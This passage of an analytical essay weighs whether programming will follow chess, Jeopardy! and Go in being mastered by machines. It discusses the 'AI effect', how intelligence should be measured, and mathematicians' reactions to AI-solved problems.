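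*Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* (2026), a blog post by a teacher in a computer science department, collects similar forecasts. James Martin published the book *Application Development Without Programmers* in 1981. In 1987 the Israeli newspaper Maariv called programming "a profession with no future", partly because new tools had halved development times. According to the post, the number of people who program rose after each announcement.

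American job figures suggest that programming work has shifted towards design. Official statistics distinguish computer programmers, who write code to someone else's design, from software developers, who also work out what to build. Each group had about 700,000 workers in 2000. By 2019 there were 425,000 programmers and 1.71 million developers, so the extinction Simon predicted may be under way for programmers in the narrow sense. The blogger concludes that the work "moved up a level" as machines took over the lower one.

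But a firm that renames its programmers "developers" changes these figures without changing anyone's work. Some of the work also went abroad. Mithas and colleagues report that India's software industry association counted 430,000 people in IT and outsourced business services in 2001 and 3.86 million in 2017. They argue that the jobs easiest to send abroad are also the easiest to automate, since offshoring and automation both require someone to spell out the work. The American figures alone can't show how much of the fall was due to automation.

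### Did the machines take over any thinking?

In the blogger's view, each new tool since the 1940s removed a "chore" and left the "mission" unchanged, which is to decide exactly what a program should do and to answer for that decision. On this reading, compilers and coding agents have automated only the clerical part of programming, and there is little reason to expect them to automate the rest.

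One part of the work does fit this account. In Turing's plan, a section checked whether a customer's problem was consistent and in a suitable form before anyone prepared instructions. Assemblers and Fortran did not remove that job, and somebody still has to do it for the physiotherapist's request.

Programmers in the early 1950s saw writing efficient code as the reason their work needed human inventiveness, not as a chore. After Fortran's compiler did enough of this work to compete with them, people stopped counting it as the creative part of programming. This is an example of the AI effect, the tendency to stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it.

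Backus wrote that the programmers "rightly" saw their work as creative. Writing fast code for those machines took thought, and so did building the compiler. Once Backus's team had put general methods into it, other people no longer had to do the same thinking for every program, just as Turing's mathematicians could forget how interpolation worked. This suggests a more modest version of the blogger's view, in which machines take over only the thinking that people have already reduced to a method. That describes compilers well, but it fits language models less well because they learn from examples of code and can pick up ways of working that nobody has written down as a method.

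If the blogger is right that machines have left the thinking alone, the list of what programmers count as thinking should stay the same after each new tool. If people instead keep redefining thinking, items should drop off the list soon after a machine can do them. Writing efficient code dropped off, while clarifying the request stayed on. But until recently hardly any tool in practical use could attempt to clarify an ordinary client's request, so the fact that it stayed on the list is little evidence of whether a machine could do it.

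A better test needs a list of what makes programming hard, written before machines attempted it. Brooks provided one in 1986, when he named specifying, designing and testing a program's interlocking concepts as the hard part. If coding agents come to do these things as well as people must, and defenders of human programming then say that the real thinking was always somewhere else, they are redefining programming. If agents keep failing, Brooks's list will have held up against a serious attempt to automate these tasks.

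The blogger's list is harder to use this way because it includes answering for decisions, which is a matter of responsibility rather than thought. Deciding what a program should do can be tested, at least in part. The blogger finds the AI most valuable when it stops, before building anything, to ask for the user's assumptions and reasons. The blogger calls this specifying and considers it the part of programming that no tool has ever made easier, yet here the AI asks the questions and the user answers them as a client would.

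## Chess, Jeopardy! and Go before and after the machines won

The argument from past cases starts with the historical claim that people called certain tasks essentially human and machines then mastered them. Checking this requires knowing who said what before each machine won, and whether the same people said something different afterwards.

### Mental arithmetic

People once saw skill at arithmetic as a sign of genius. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, which draws on the historian Lorraine Daston, Enlightenment thinkers regarded intelligence as a form of calculation and great minds as proficient calculators. The story of the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss's brilliance at arithmetic was one of the last of its kind.

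The change began during the French Revolution, when the engineer Gaspard de Prony organised the calculation of new mathematical tables, some to 25 decimal places. He borrowed Adam Smith's idea of dividing labour. A few excellent mathematicians devised the formulas, seven or eight people with training in analysis worked below them, and 70 or 80 unskilled workers did millions of additions and subtractions. After that, calculation looked like mechanical work. Charles Babbage set out to replace the workers with machinery. When Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon devised the first intelligence test in 1905, they left calculation out.

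In Gigerenzer and Goldstein's account, arithmetic lost its prestige before any machine took it over. This happened once Prony had split the work into steps that needed no insight, and people whom nobody considered geniuses were doing it.

### Chess

In his 1945 proposal for the Automatic Computing Engine, Turing called chess a mark of intelligence and expected a machine to master it. He wrote that a machine could fairly easily play a rather bad game of chess, and that the game would be bad "because chess requires intelligence". But he added that a machine could probably display intelligence if people accepted occasional serious mistakes, and could then play "very good chess". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* quotes the whole passage.

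Other computing pioneers thought much the same. Claude Shannon explained in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) how an ordinary computer could play a tolerably good game. He added, in a passage that The New Atlantis quotes, that such a machine would force people either to "admit the possibility of mechanized thinking" or to narrow their idea of thinking. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. In 1968 David Levy, an International Master, bet that no computer would beat him in the next ten years, and *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) records that he won the bet.

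Douglas Hofstadter made the best-known forecast on the other side. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he speculated that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program able to do so would have general intelligence, the ability to acquire new skills across many kinds of task, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and preferred to talk about poetry.

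The machine that eventually won, IBM's Deep Blue, used a method that Turing and the economist David Champernowne had tried out on paper in 1948. Their rules gave a pawn 10 points, a knight or bishop 30, a rook 50 and a queen 100, with small bonuses for things like castling. Suppose that White can capture a pawn with the queen, but Black can then capture the queen. White gains 10 and loses 100, a result of −90. White can also capture a knight with a bishop and lose the bishop, for a result of 0. The program scores each move by the reply that is worst for White, so it compares −90 with 0 and exchanges the bishop. This is called minimax. If the program has already found the 0, it can reject the queen's capture as soon as it finds one reply that wins the queen, and skip Black's other replies. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, Turing needed about half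 an hour to calculate each move by hand.

Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them on some 8,000 features, which its engineers had refined with the help of grandmasters. The philosopher Jack Copeland writes, in an introduction to Turing's 1953 essay on chess, that Deep Blue searched up to fourteen turns ahead. Strong human players, by contrast, depend less on search than weaker ones do and more on recognising familiar arrangements of pieces, according to experiments cited by Temtsin and Bartneck (2026) in *Turing's First Imitation Game*.

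Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost his first game against Deep Blue in February 1996 but won the match 4–2. An improved Deep Blue won the rematch, which ended in New York on 11 May 1997, by 3½–2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) later listed complaints that IBM had refused to let Kasparov study the machine's earlier games and had dismantled it straight after the match. But the complaints stopped mattering in 2006, when a program running on an ordinary desktop computer beat the next champion, Vladimir Kramnik.

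Some people took the 1997 result as a blow to human uniqueness. *The Play's the Thing*, a 2026 conference paper on the history of games in AI, quotes a reaction that the machine had dominated man "in the one area where he was unique and unchallenged". Specialists were often less impressed. Joe Hoane, one of Deep Blue's own programmers, said it was "not an artificial intelligence project in any way", because it won through sheer speed of calculation. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", complained in *Science* that chess programming had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race. Copeland thinks the projects leading to Deep Blue taught researchers little or nothing about human thought.

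In The American Scholar, Mark Halpern goes further and argues that the computer "does not play chess at all". He says chess tests human concentration, memory and stamina, which pose no difficulty for a computer. He also says it depends on recognising situations that resemble earlier ones, which Deep Blue largely did not do. But a person who never tired or forgot would still be playing chess, so a computer's freedom from those limits doesn't show that it isn't playing. Deep Blue and Kasparov did differ in their use of resemblance, but later programs learned to judge positions from patterns.

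### Jeopardy!

Jeopardy! contestants race to press a buzzer and respond to clues that are full of puns and allusions and can be about almost anything. The show never had the intellectual reputation of chess, but answering its clues was beyond the computers of the early 2000s. Ken Jennings, who had won 74 games in a row in 2004, said in a 2013 talk that he had expected to beat IBM's machine because he had taken classes in AI and knew that no computer could do what the game required. He was recalling this after the match, so it is weaker evidence than a published forecast would be.

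IBM's Watson first worked out from the clue what kind of thing the answer should be, such as a person or a city. It then searched a large store of encyclopedias, news articles and other texts, and collected up to several hundred candidate answers. For each candidate, it retrieved further passages and ran dozens of scoring programs. One might check whether the candidate was the right kind of thing, another whether the dates fitted, and another how closely a passage's wording matched the clue. A statistical model trained on old clues with known answers then combined each candidate's scores into a single confidence. Watson pressed the buzzer only if the best candidate's confidence was high enough.

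Watson's most famous mistake shows how its scoring worked. In the category "U.S. Cities", the clue asked for a city whose largest airport was named for a World War II hero and whose second largest was named for a battle. Watson answered Toronto instead of Chicago. Category names on the show are often loose or joking, so Watson had learned to give them little weight and did not rule out a Canadian city. It had bet only $947, and its confidence in the answer was about 14%. That was too low for it to buzz in, but every contestant has to respond in the final round.

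Over two games aired in February 2011, Watson won $77,147, Jennings $24,000 and Brad Rutter, another champion, $21,600. Part of the lead came from the buzzer. Aaronson thought that if the contestants had taken turns, Watson would still have done amazingly well, but the match would have been much closer. David Ferrucci, who led the IBM team, answered such criticism by saying that people could hear the host and anticipate the end of the clue, while Watson could not. One of Aaronson's readers said this answer was misleading because the buzzer greatly favoured Watson in practice.

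The philosopher John Searle wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* a week after the match that IBM had built an ingenious program but not a machine that could think. He argued that Watson did not understand the questions or its answers, or know that it had won. He had been making the same objection to computers in general since 1980, with his Chinese Room thought experiment. Jennings, who was more worried about jobs, wrote in *Slate* that he and Rutter were the first knowledge workers the new "thinking" machines had put out of work, but would not be the last.

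Aaronson called Watson impressive and said it had moved his guess about when machines would overtake people from 5,000 years away to 4,000, adding that he had made up both numbers. Jeopardy! is less formal than chess but much more formal than open conversation, and he asked, more usefully, how many more steps of that size remained. IBM's next step was medicine. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a project to have Watson advise on cancer treatment and then shelved it, and IBM sold most of its Watson health business in 2022. Every Jeopardy! clue has a known answer to score against, whereas a patient's best treatment is often uncertain, and doctors may record it in notes that a program can barely use. Much of software engineering is closer to medicine than to Jeopardy! in this respect.

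### Go

In Go, two players take turns placing identical stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A few weeks after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go, "maybe even longer". Hut pointed out that a reasonably intelligent person could learn to beat every existing program in a few months. George Johnson, the article's author, wrote that when a computer defeated a Go champion, it would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming as good as the real thing.

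There were good reasons to expect a long wait. A chess player usually has about 35 legal moves and a Go player about 250. If *b* is the number of moves available at each turn, looking twelve single moves ahead means considering *b*¹² sequences. Rejecting bad moves early can reduce this to about 2 × *b*⁶ at best. For chess that is 3.7 billion positions, which Deep Blue could examine in about 18 seconds. For Go it is 490 trillion, which would take 28 days at the same speed for a single move.

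Go programs were also bad at estimating who was ahead, so faster computers alone would not have been enough. Counting the pieces gives a fair first estimate in chess, but in Go every stone is worth the same, and a group that looks safe may turn out to be lost fifty moves later. From 2006, programs made this estimate by playing many partly random games from a position to the end and counting the wins, which brought them to strong amateur level. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had pioneered the method, guessed that beating a top professional might take another ten years.

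It took less than two years. AlphaGo, from Google's AI company DeepMind, added two neural networks to this kind of search. DeepMind trained the first, the policy network, on about 30 million positions from strong players' online games until it could predict the human's next move 57% of the time. The researchers then had a copy of the network play earlier versions of itself and rewarded it for winning. They used the stronger copy's games to train the second, the value network, which estimates from the board alone how likely each side is to win.

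During a game, AlphaGo explored one line of play after another. In simplified form, it chose the move to explore next by the highest value of

*Q* + *P* / (1 + *N*)

where *Q* is the move's average result so far, *P* is the probability that the policy network gives it, and *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it. Suppose that one move has an average of 0.50, a probability of 0.4 and nine tries, and another has 0.48, 0.2 and one try. The first scores 0.50 + 0.4/10 = 0.54 and the second 0.48 + 0.2/2 = 0.58, so AlphaGo explores the second, although the first has done slightly better so far. At the end of each line, it combined the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game. After many repetitions, it played the move it had explored most. In an early match it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

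Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best Go players of his generation, predicted that he would beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1. He lost 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. The most famous move of the match was move 37 of the second game, when AlphaGo placed a stone further from the edge than players normally would at that stage. AlphaGo's policy network estimated a chance of about one in 10,000 that a human would choose the move, but its search favoured it anyway. Some commentators first took it for a mistake. Fan Hui, the European champion, whom AlphaGo had beaten five months earlier, said it was "not a human move" and called it beautiful. Lee later said that he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine that calculated probabilities, until this move convinced him that it was creative. He won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo's network had rated just as unlikely.

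In 2017 a successor, AlphaZero, was given only the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and learned them by playing against itself. In its first chess match against Stockfish, then the strongest chess program, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, according to The New Atlantis.

Superhuman Go programs still had simple weaknesses. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to search for flaws in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponent won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into ignoring a threat to a large ring of its own stones. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, then learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a top program. A program can therefore outplay every champion and still miss a danger that a club player would easily see, and the same may be true of programs that write code.

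### Did the same people change their minds?

A few people called a game uniquely human and then more or less changed the standard after a machine won. Critics of the "essentially human" claim sometimes tell this history as if one group had done this for every game. Hofstadter told *The New York Times* in February 1996, after Deep Blue's first win in a single game, "My God, I used to think chess required thought." He now believed a machine could bypass thought in chess, as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. He changed his view openly, more than a year before Kasparov lost a match. When Johnson returned to Go in April 2016, he stressed how many people it had taken to build AlphaGo and did not declare that his own test had been passed.

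Kasparov also came to think less of the machine he had played. In 1996 he wrote in *Time* that he had sensed "a new kind of intelligence across the table", but by 2010 he was comparing Deep Blue's intelligence to that of a programmable alarm clock. Lee's opinion of AlphaGo rose, since he first saw it as merely a machine and later as creative.

Other critics had never accepted the games as tests. In 1993, four years before Kasparov's defeat, Noam Chomsky remarked that a computer beating a grandmaster is about as interesting as a bulldozer winning a weightlifting contest. Searle made the same argument about Watson that he had made about computers in 1980. Neither changed his standard after the machines won. Turing had described in 1948 why people might not credit a machine with intelligence. In a passage that Temtsin and Bartneck quote, he wrote that if people can explain and predict a machine's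 behaviour, they have "little temptation to imagine intelligence".

The people who most closely associated chess with the human mind were often trying to build machines that played it. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They hoped to show that machines could think, so they are poor examples of the belief that thinking is uniquely human.

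The first premise of the inductive argument is therefore true only in a weaker form. Many people called chess and Go signs of intelligence, but it is much harder to find prominent people who said that no machine could ever win. Hut's forecast about Go counts as "not soon" because it concerned when a machine would win. Simon's predicted date for chess was thirty years too early, and Hut's for Go was at least eighty years too late.

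Hofstadter's forecast matters more for programming because he gave a reason for it, which was that playing chess better than anyone would take general intelligence. Deep Blue could only play chess, so the reason was wrong. People who argue that programming needs human-level AI, as mort‑ora‑y does, make the same inference about a different task, and need to show why it works better there. It may work better, since programs deal with the whole world rather than 64 squares. Unlike Deep Blue, the language models inside coding agents can also do other things, such as discuss poetry.

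It is easier to judge whether critics have changed their standard if they stated it in advance, as two of Aaronson's readers did in 2011. Both set tests harder than beating a champion, and machines have since passed them. One reader dismissed systems like Watson as "recordings of dead men being played on a machine", and said the next great challenge was a machine that could go from little more than the rules of chess to grandmaster play on its own. AlphaZero did that six years later. The other doubted that chess programs really played the game, since the same methods did not work for Go. AlphaZero used one learning method for both games.

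### What became of human play

Professional chess survived, but players prepare differently. The New Atlantis reported in 2019 that top players often arrive with at least their first fifteen moves worked out, and run chess programs around the clock to find them. Judit Polgár, once the youngest grandmaster in history, said the computer often showed her that her ideas were creative but "not necessarily good ones". Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, then ranked sixth in the world, warned that if players get used to following the computer's lines, their brains "will not switch on" during a game.

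All twelve regular games of the 2018 world championship ended in draws, and many commentators blame computer preparation for such results. The evidence is mixed. An analysis that the magazine cites found that draws had become up to three times as common since 1850, but slightly less common since about 1990, when chess programs became strong.

Chess programs have made the game easier for spectators to follow. Broadcasts show a running score, such as +0.46 for a small advantage to White, so people who could not judge a position can see who is winning. Steinar Gunderson, who built a popular site for following Magnus Carlsen's games, thinks chess on Norwegian television depends on this analysis, as well as on Carlsen being Norwegian. While Carlsen defended his title in 2018, much stronger programs were playing one another online, but the chess world watched Carlsen because people who follow chess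 care who is playing. A patient who books an appointment online has no such reason to care who wrote the page.

The magazine also reported that people working with chess programs played better than any program alone, and that many saw such teams as a model for working with AI. That advantage has become hard to find. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult programs, almost all top-level games now end in draws, so people can add very little to the programs' play.

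In Go, professionals began to copy the machines' openings and to find new moves of their own. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a Go program to rate 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of their decisions had barely changed for decades, then rose clearly after AlphaGo. Moves that nobody had played before in the same position became more common and better. Lee retired in November 2019. He said that even if he became the best player in the world, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated".

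## Whether changing the definition of intelligence is a mistake

Hofstadter stopped believing that chess requires thought after seeing a computer play it well, and Kasparov later compared Deep Blue, the machine that beat him, to an alarm clock. Critics of the "essentially human" claim see such changes of mind as cheating. If people can redefine intelligence whenever a machine catches up, then nothing a machine does could count against the claim. But people also change their minds because they have learned something, as they did about chess from Deep Blue.

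### The AI effect

Pamela McCorduck, who wrote a history of AI, gave the best-known description of the AI effect. She wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to play good draughts or solve some simple problem, a chorus of critics said "that's not thinking". The roboticist Rodney Brooks (not the Fred Brooks of *No Silver Bullet*) similarly complained in 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they call it just computation. Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the shortest version, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet.

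Tesler's line is a good joke about critics, but as a definition it would make machine intelligence impossible, because any task would stop counting as evidence of intelligence as soon as a machine could do it. The claim that machines lack intelligence would then be true by definition and would provide no information about machines.

People can also err in the other direction, by readily seeing a mind in a simple program. This is the ELIZA effect, and *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) calls the AI effect its counterpart. ELIZA was a 1966 chatbot that ran on prewritten psychological prompts.

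Turing foresaw both errors. In a section of his 1948 report called "Intelligence as an Emotional Concept", he wrote that whether people regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. Two people could disagree about the same machine because one of them had worked out its rules. In Turing's imitation game, a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Gonçalves thinks Turing wanted ordinary people as judges partly because experts on machines would have been too quick to explain the machine's behaviour away.

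Turing was describing how people react, and that doesn't settle which of the two is right. But understanding how something works can't be enough to show that it isn't intelligent. If it were, a complete explanation of the brain would prove that people are unintelligent.

### Experiments on the reaction to AI

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed during AlphaGo's victories that people often sounded defensive and turned the conversation to what AI still couldn't do. They suspected people were treating AI as a rival group and redefining what it means to be human in order to stay different from it. They tested this in five studies with 5,111 participants in total, which Simmons (2023) describes in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*.

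Santoro and Monin listed 20 human attributes. They expected people to see ten of them as shared with AI, such as using logic, using language and recognising faces, and the other ten as distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed this division: respondents rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

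In the main experiment, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings. Further experiments tested other explanations, such as participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find, and the last showed that mentioning progress in AI was enough to produce the effect. Simmons does not report the size of the increase.

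The researchers also predicted that people who read about AI would rate shared attributes such as logic as less central to being human, but the participants did not. So although Santoro and Monin call their finding "the AI effect", it differs from the one McCorduck described. The critics she described stopped counting a task as intelligence once a machine could do it. These participants only attached more importance to other attributes, such as love, which people can do without thinking less of arithmetic. They were also rating what is essential to being human, not what counts as intelligence.

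The participants read about AI before ChatGPT made language models widely known. In a summary for SPSP, a society of social and personality psychologists, Santoro and Monin ask whether people who use such systems every day still feel threatened. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* reports the nearest later experiments, which used robots. When a robot that danced and showed emotion had abilities similar to a person's, participants went on to see people as less human. But when the same kind of robot had superhuman powers such as X-ray vision, they saw people as more human. People's reactions may therefore depend on how far ahead of them they think the machine is.

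Experiments with art come closer to showing the unfairness that critics complain about. In *Defending humankind*, Kobe Millet and colleagues ran four experiments with 1,708 people, who judged the same artwork less creative and felt less awe when it was labelled as made by AI. Alwin de Rooij combined nearly 200 results from such studies in a meta-analysis. According to PsyPost's *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works*, he found that the label changes even how people see an image's colours and brightness. Some people may care who made a picture, just as chess fans care who is playing. But reviewers are no longer judging the code if they find a fault in it only after learning that a machine wrote it.

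### Why skill means less in a machine

Critics who complain about the AI effect often point to a double standard, in which a person who beat the world chess champion would count as very bright but a computer that did the same does not. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, answers that the two cases differ as evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using abilities that would also have served to learn many other things. Deep Blue didn't have to learn chess this way, because its engineers built it to play chess. Chollet says that people who complain of an AI effect confuse the engineers' intelligence with the program they produced.

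Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. He argues that developers can get a system to any level of skill at one task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. So skill at a single task doesn't demonstrate intelligence unless the task is itself to learn many new skills.

Bailey, in *Reframing the "AI Effect"*, describes the same history as a discovery about tasks. People had assumed that the only way to play great chess was the human way, and a narrow system, built for one job, proved them wrong. Bailey concludes that such successes do not measure progress towards general intelligence, and recommends that researchers stick to problems that narrow systems can solve. That goes too far, because the language models in today's coding agents came from work on understanding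 language, which Bailey regarded as a gamble that only a company like Google could afford, and they do many jobs that nobody built them for.

Chollet's argument does not show that machines can't take over a task. He accepts that skill is the right measure when people only want a task done as specified, but it is inadequate when a system has to cope with situations its creators did not plan for. Programming includes both kinds of work. A program that sorts a list of appointments only has to sort, but whoever maintains the booking page has to cope when the payment company changes its message format without warning. If maintaining such pages well takes general intelligence, then a machine that does it has some; otherwise, a narrow machine will be enough.

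### Working out how much a test proves

A calculation with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows when it is reasonable to lose interest in a test. Suppose that before Deep Blue, someone thinks there is a 1% chance that any given chess-playing system has general intelligence. They expect a general system to beat the world champion 90% of the time and a narrow one to do so only 5% of the time. Out of 10,000 systems, 100 are general and 90 of those win. The other 9,900 are narrow, and 495 of them win. So 90 of the 585 winners are general, and the chance that a winner is general is

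0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%

Winning is then fairly good evidence, because it makes general intelligence about fifteen times as likely as before.

Engineers then find a narrow method that also wins 90% of the time. Now 8,910 of the 9,900 narrow systems win, so only 90 of the 9,000 winners are general. The chance that a winner is general is back to 1%, so winning at chess is no longer evidence of general intelligence.

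"General intelligence" means the same thing in both calculations. Only the estimate of how often narrow systems win has changed. People who stopped treating chess as a test after 1997 may therefore have dropped a test that turned out to be bad, without redefining intelligence.

In this calculation, the sceptic would be cheating if they raised the 5% to 90% just because a machine had won. They need separate evidence that the winner was narrow, which they had for Deep Blue, since it could only play chess.

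This is harder to say of a language model that writes programs, discusses poetry and solves mathematical problems. Suppose that one system passes two unrelated tests, that it was built for neither, and that each test separates general from narrow systems as well as chess once seemed to. General systems are then 18 times as likely as narrow ones to pass each test (0.9/0.05). The odds that the system is general start at 1 to 99 and rise to 324 to 99 (18 × 18 = 324) after two passes, a probability of about 77%. But this assumes that a narrow system that passes one test is no more likely than other narrow systems to pass the second. That is doubtful for a model whose training text covered both subjects, since the same training may have produced both skills.

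### When a revision is fair

A new standard for intelligence is more credible if people stated it before machines met the old one, if they also apply it to humans, and if a machine could in principle meet it.

Two of Turing's critics meet the first condition. According to Gonçalves, Turing accepted chess as a test of machine intelligence until 1949, when Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi objected that the game was bound by rules. They wanted a machine to master human language instead. They raised this objection nearly half a century before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, so they can't have been trying to explain away his defeat. Machines could also meet their standard, since language models now converse so well that people can't reliably tell them from humans.

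Klowden and Tao (2026) describe what happens when people ignore these conditions in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*. Some people give human intellect a special status that no imitation could earn, however good. Klowden and Tao compare this to the "No True Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone claims that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge, hears of one who does, and replies that no *true* Scotsman does. Nothing can then count against the claim. Similarly, a person can say that a machine lacks "true" understanding no matter what it does. Klowden and Tao warn that this position could shrink into a "god of the gaps", in which people defend an ever shorter list of things that AI hasn't yet done.

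People also fail the second condition, because they are unreliable. They are good at some things and oddly bad at others, and they sometimes succeed through luck or rote memory. People forgive this in each other, but when an AI system is unreliable in the same ways, they often take it as proof that it isn't thinking at all.

For now, Klowden and Tao suggest testing whether the maker of a proof or an artwork can coherently explain and defend the process that led to it. Naur similarly said that programmers must be able to explain and justify their code. A machine could pass this test, and people can now check whether critics stick to it. But many skilled people would do badly on it, because they can't say how they arrived at their best ideas.

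In the same paper, from March 2026, Klowden and Tao wrote that a fully autonomous AI could not yet resolve deep mathematical conjectures. They warned that new advances might make what they said out of date. Six months later, Tao signed a statement accepting that language models could solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics.

### What mathematicians say their work is for

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published that statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), on 11 September. Three days earlier, OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, as Howlett (2026) reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. The medallists argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, the real goal. They fear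 that AI companies will mass-produce answers that nobody has time to understand, and that mathematicians will stop passing ideas on to one another.

This can look like the AI effect. When AI systems did well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, mathematicians pointed out that research problems are much harder and can take nine years instead of nine hours. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* reports several such reactions. In February 2026, AI models solved more than half of the ten research-level questions in the First Proof challenge, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). By September they were solving famous open problems, and leading mathematicians were saying that solving problems was never the point of mathematics.

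But some mathematicians had said so long before. William Thurston (1994) argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that what mathematicians accomplish is to advance human understanding of mathematics. He thought computers had made this clearer, because people still wanted to understand a proof even when they knew the theorem was true. So the medallists did not invent their standard to explain away AI's success.

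Some mathematicians never saw understanding as the main goal. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, says that some mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, while others solve problems mainly to gain understanding. He had described this range of attitudes 25 years earlier. He worries that the letter implies that many mathematicians, himself included, have the wrong temperament.

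The medallists say that when someone solved a famous problem in the past, it was a sure sign of new insight. Their argument resembles Chollet's. Solving a problem is good evidence that a person understands something new, because they need that understanding to solve it, but a machine may produce an answer without adding to anyone's understanding.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) suggests that mathematicians have been less strict with themselves than with machines. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters most, but points out that universities have long judged mathematicians by their paper and citation counts. He finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for being good at producing it. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, adds that people routinely use theorems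 they haven't fully understood. For example, the proof that classifies the finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully understand.

Whether a machine could meet the standard depends on its wording. Thurston defined mathematicians as "those humans who advance human understanding of mathematics", so no machine can be a mathematician by that definition, whatever it does. If the definition didn't require mathematicians to be human, researchers could test whether a machine meets it. They could give some students a machine's explanation of a theorem and others a mathematician's, and see which group does better on related problems.

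The medallists say that the answers were not what they wanted most, without denying that machines solve the problems or claiming that solving them never took intelligence. Programmers who say that code was never the hard part make a similar argument, but most of their clients do want the program. The physiotherapist needs to be able to rely on the booking page, but doesn't need to understand how it works.

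### How far the past cases support a forecast

The argument that programming will go the way of chess and Go depends on how people chose the examples. In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for estimating the chance of another success after *s* successes in *n* trials, when nothing else is known:

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Machines succeeded at chess, Jeopardy! and Go, three tasks out of three, so Laplace's rule of succession gives them a 4/5, or 80%, chance of succeeding at the next task. If whoever made the list left out two tasks at which machines had failed, the true record is three out of five, and the estimate falls to 4/7, or 57%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which tasks the list includes. Neither figure is a serious forecast for programming, because the rule also assumes that the tasks are alike.

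Some lists also include successes too early. Bailey quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who in 2014 listed driving a car with chess and Jeopardy! among the things AI had already done. Five years later, Chollet still named fully autonomous driving as an area where systems needed to become more robust and flexible.

One objection is that the three games, unlike much of software engineering, have fixed rules or known answers. This objection is weaker now that machines have learned conversation, which has no fixed rules or final score. Research mathematics is a mixed case, since nobody knows in advance what method will work but a computer can check a finished proof. Gowers leads a Cambridge group that tried to make computers find proofs by studying how people find them. He writes that language models can now prove interesting theorems without the group's insights, so here too machines succeeded by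 a different method.

Even in mathematics, a machine can pass the check and still get the wrong result. Klowden and Tao give the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If an AI system turns this into a formal statement but doesn't exclude zero, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a solution, and the system can produce a computer-verified proof that the theorem is false. The checking program can confirm only that the proof fits the formal statement, not that the statement is what people meant. A booking page can likewise pass all its tests and still be wrong, if the tests don't match what people meant.

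Klowden and Tao expect the parts of mathematics that a computer can't check, such as choosing which results to pursue, to be harder to train machines for. They add that mathematicians publish their successes but rarely their failed attempts, so machines have little to learn from. Programmers leave more records, because many projects keep every version of their code and reports of what went wrong. But those records rarely explain why a client wanted one thing rather than another. The recent successes are therefore stronger evidence that AI will write testable code than that it will decide what to build.

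Another objection comes from robotics. In 1988 Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving around, a contrast now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years but has had little time to refine abstract reasoning. People find the older skills easy because they are so good at them, even though the skills are complex.

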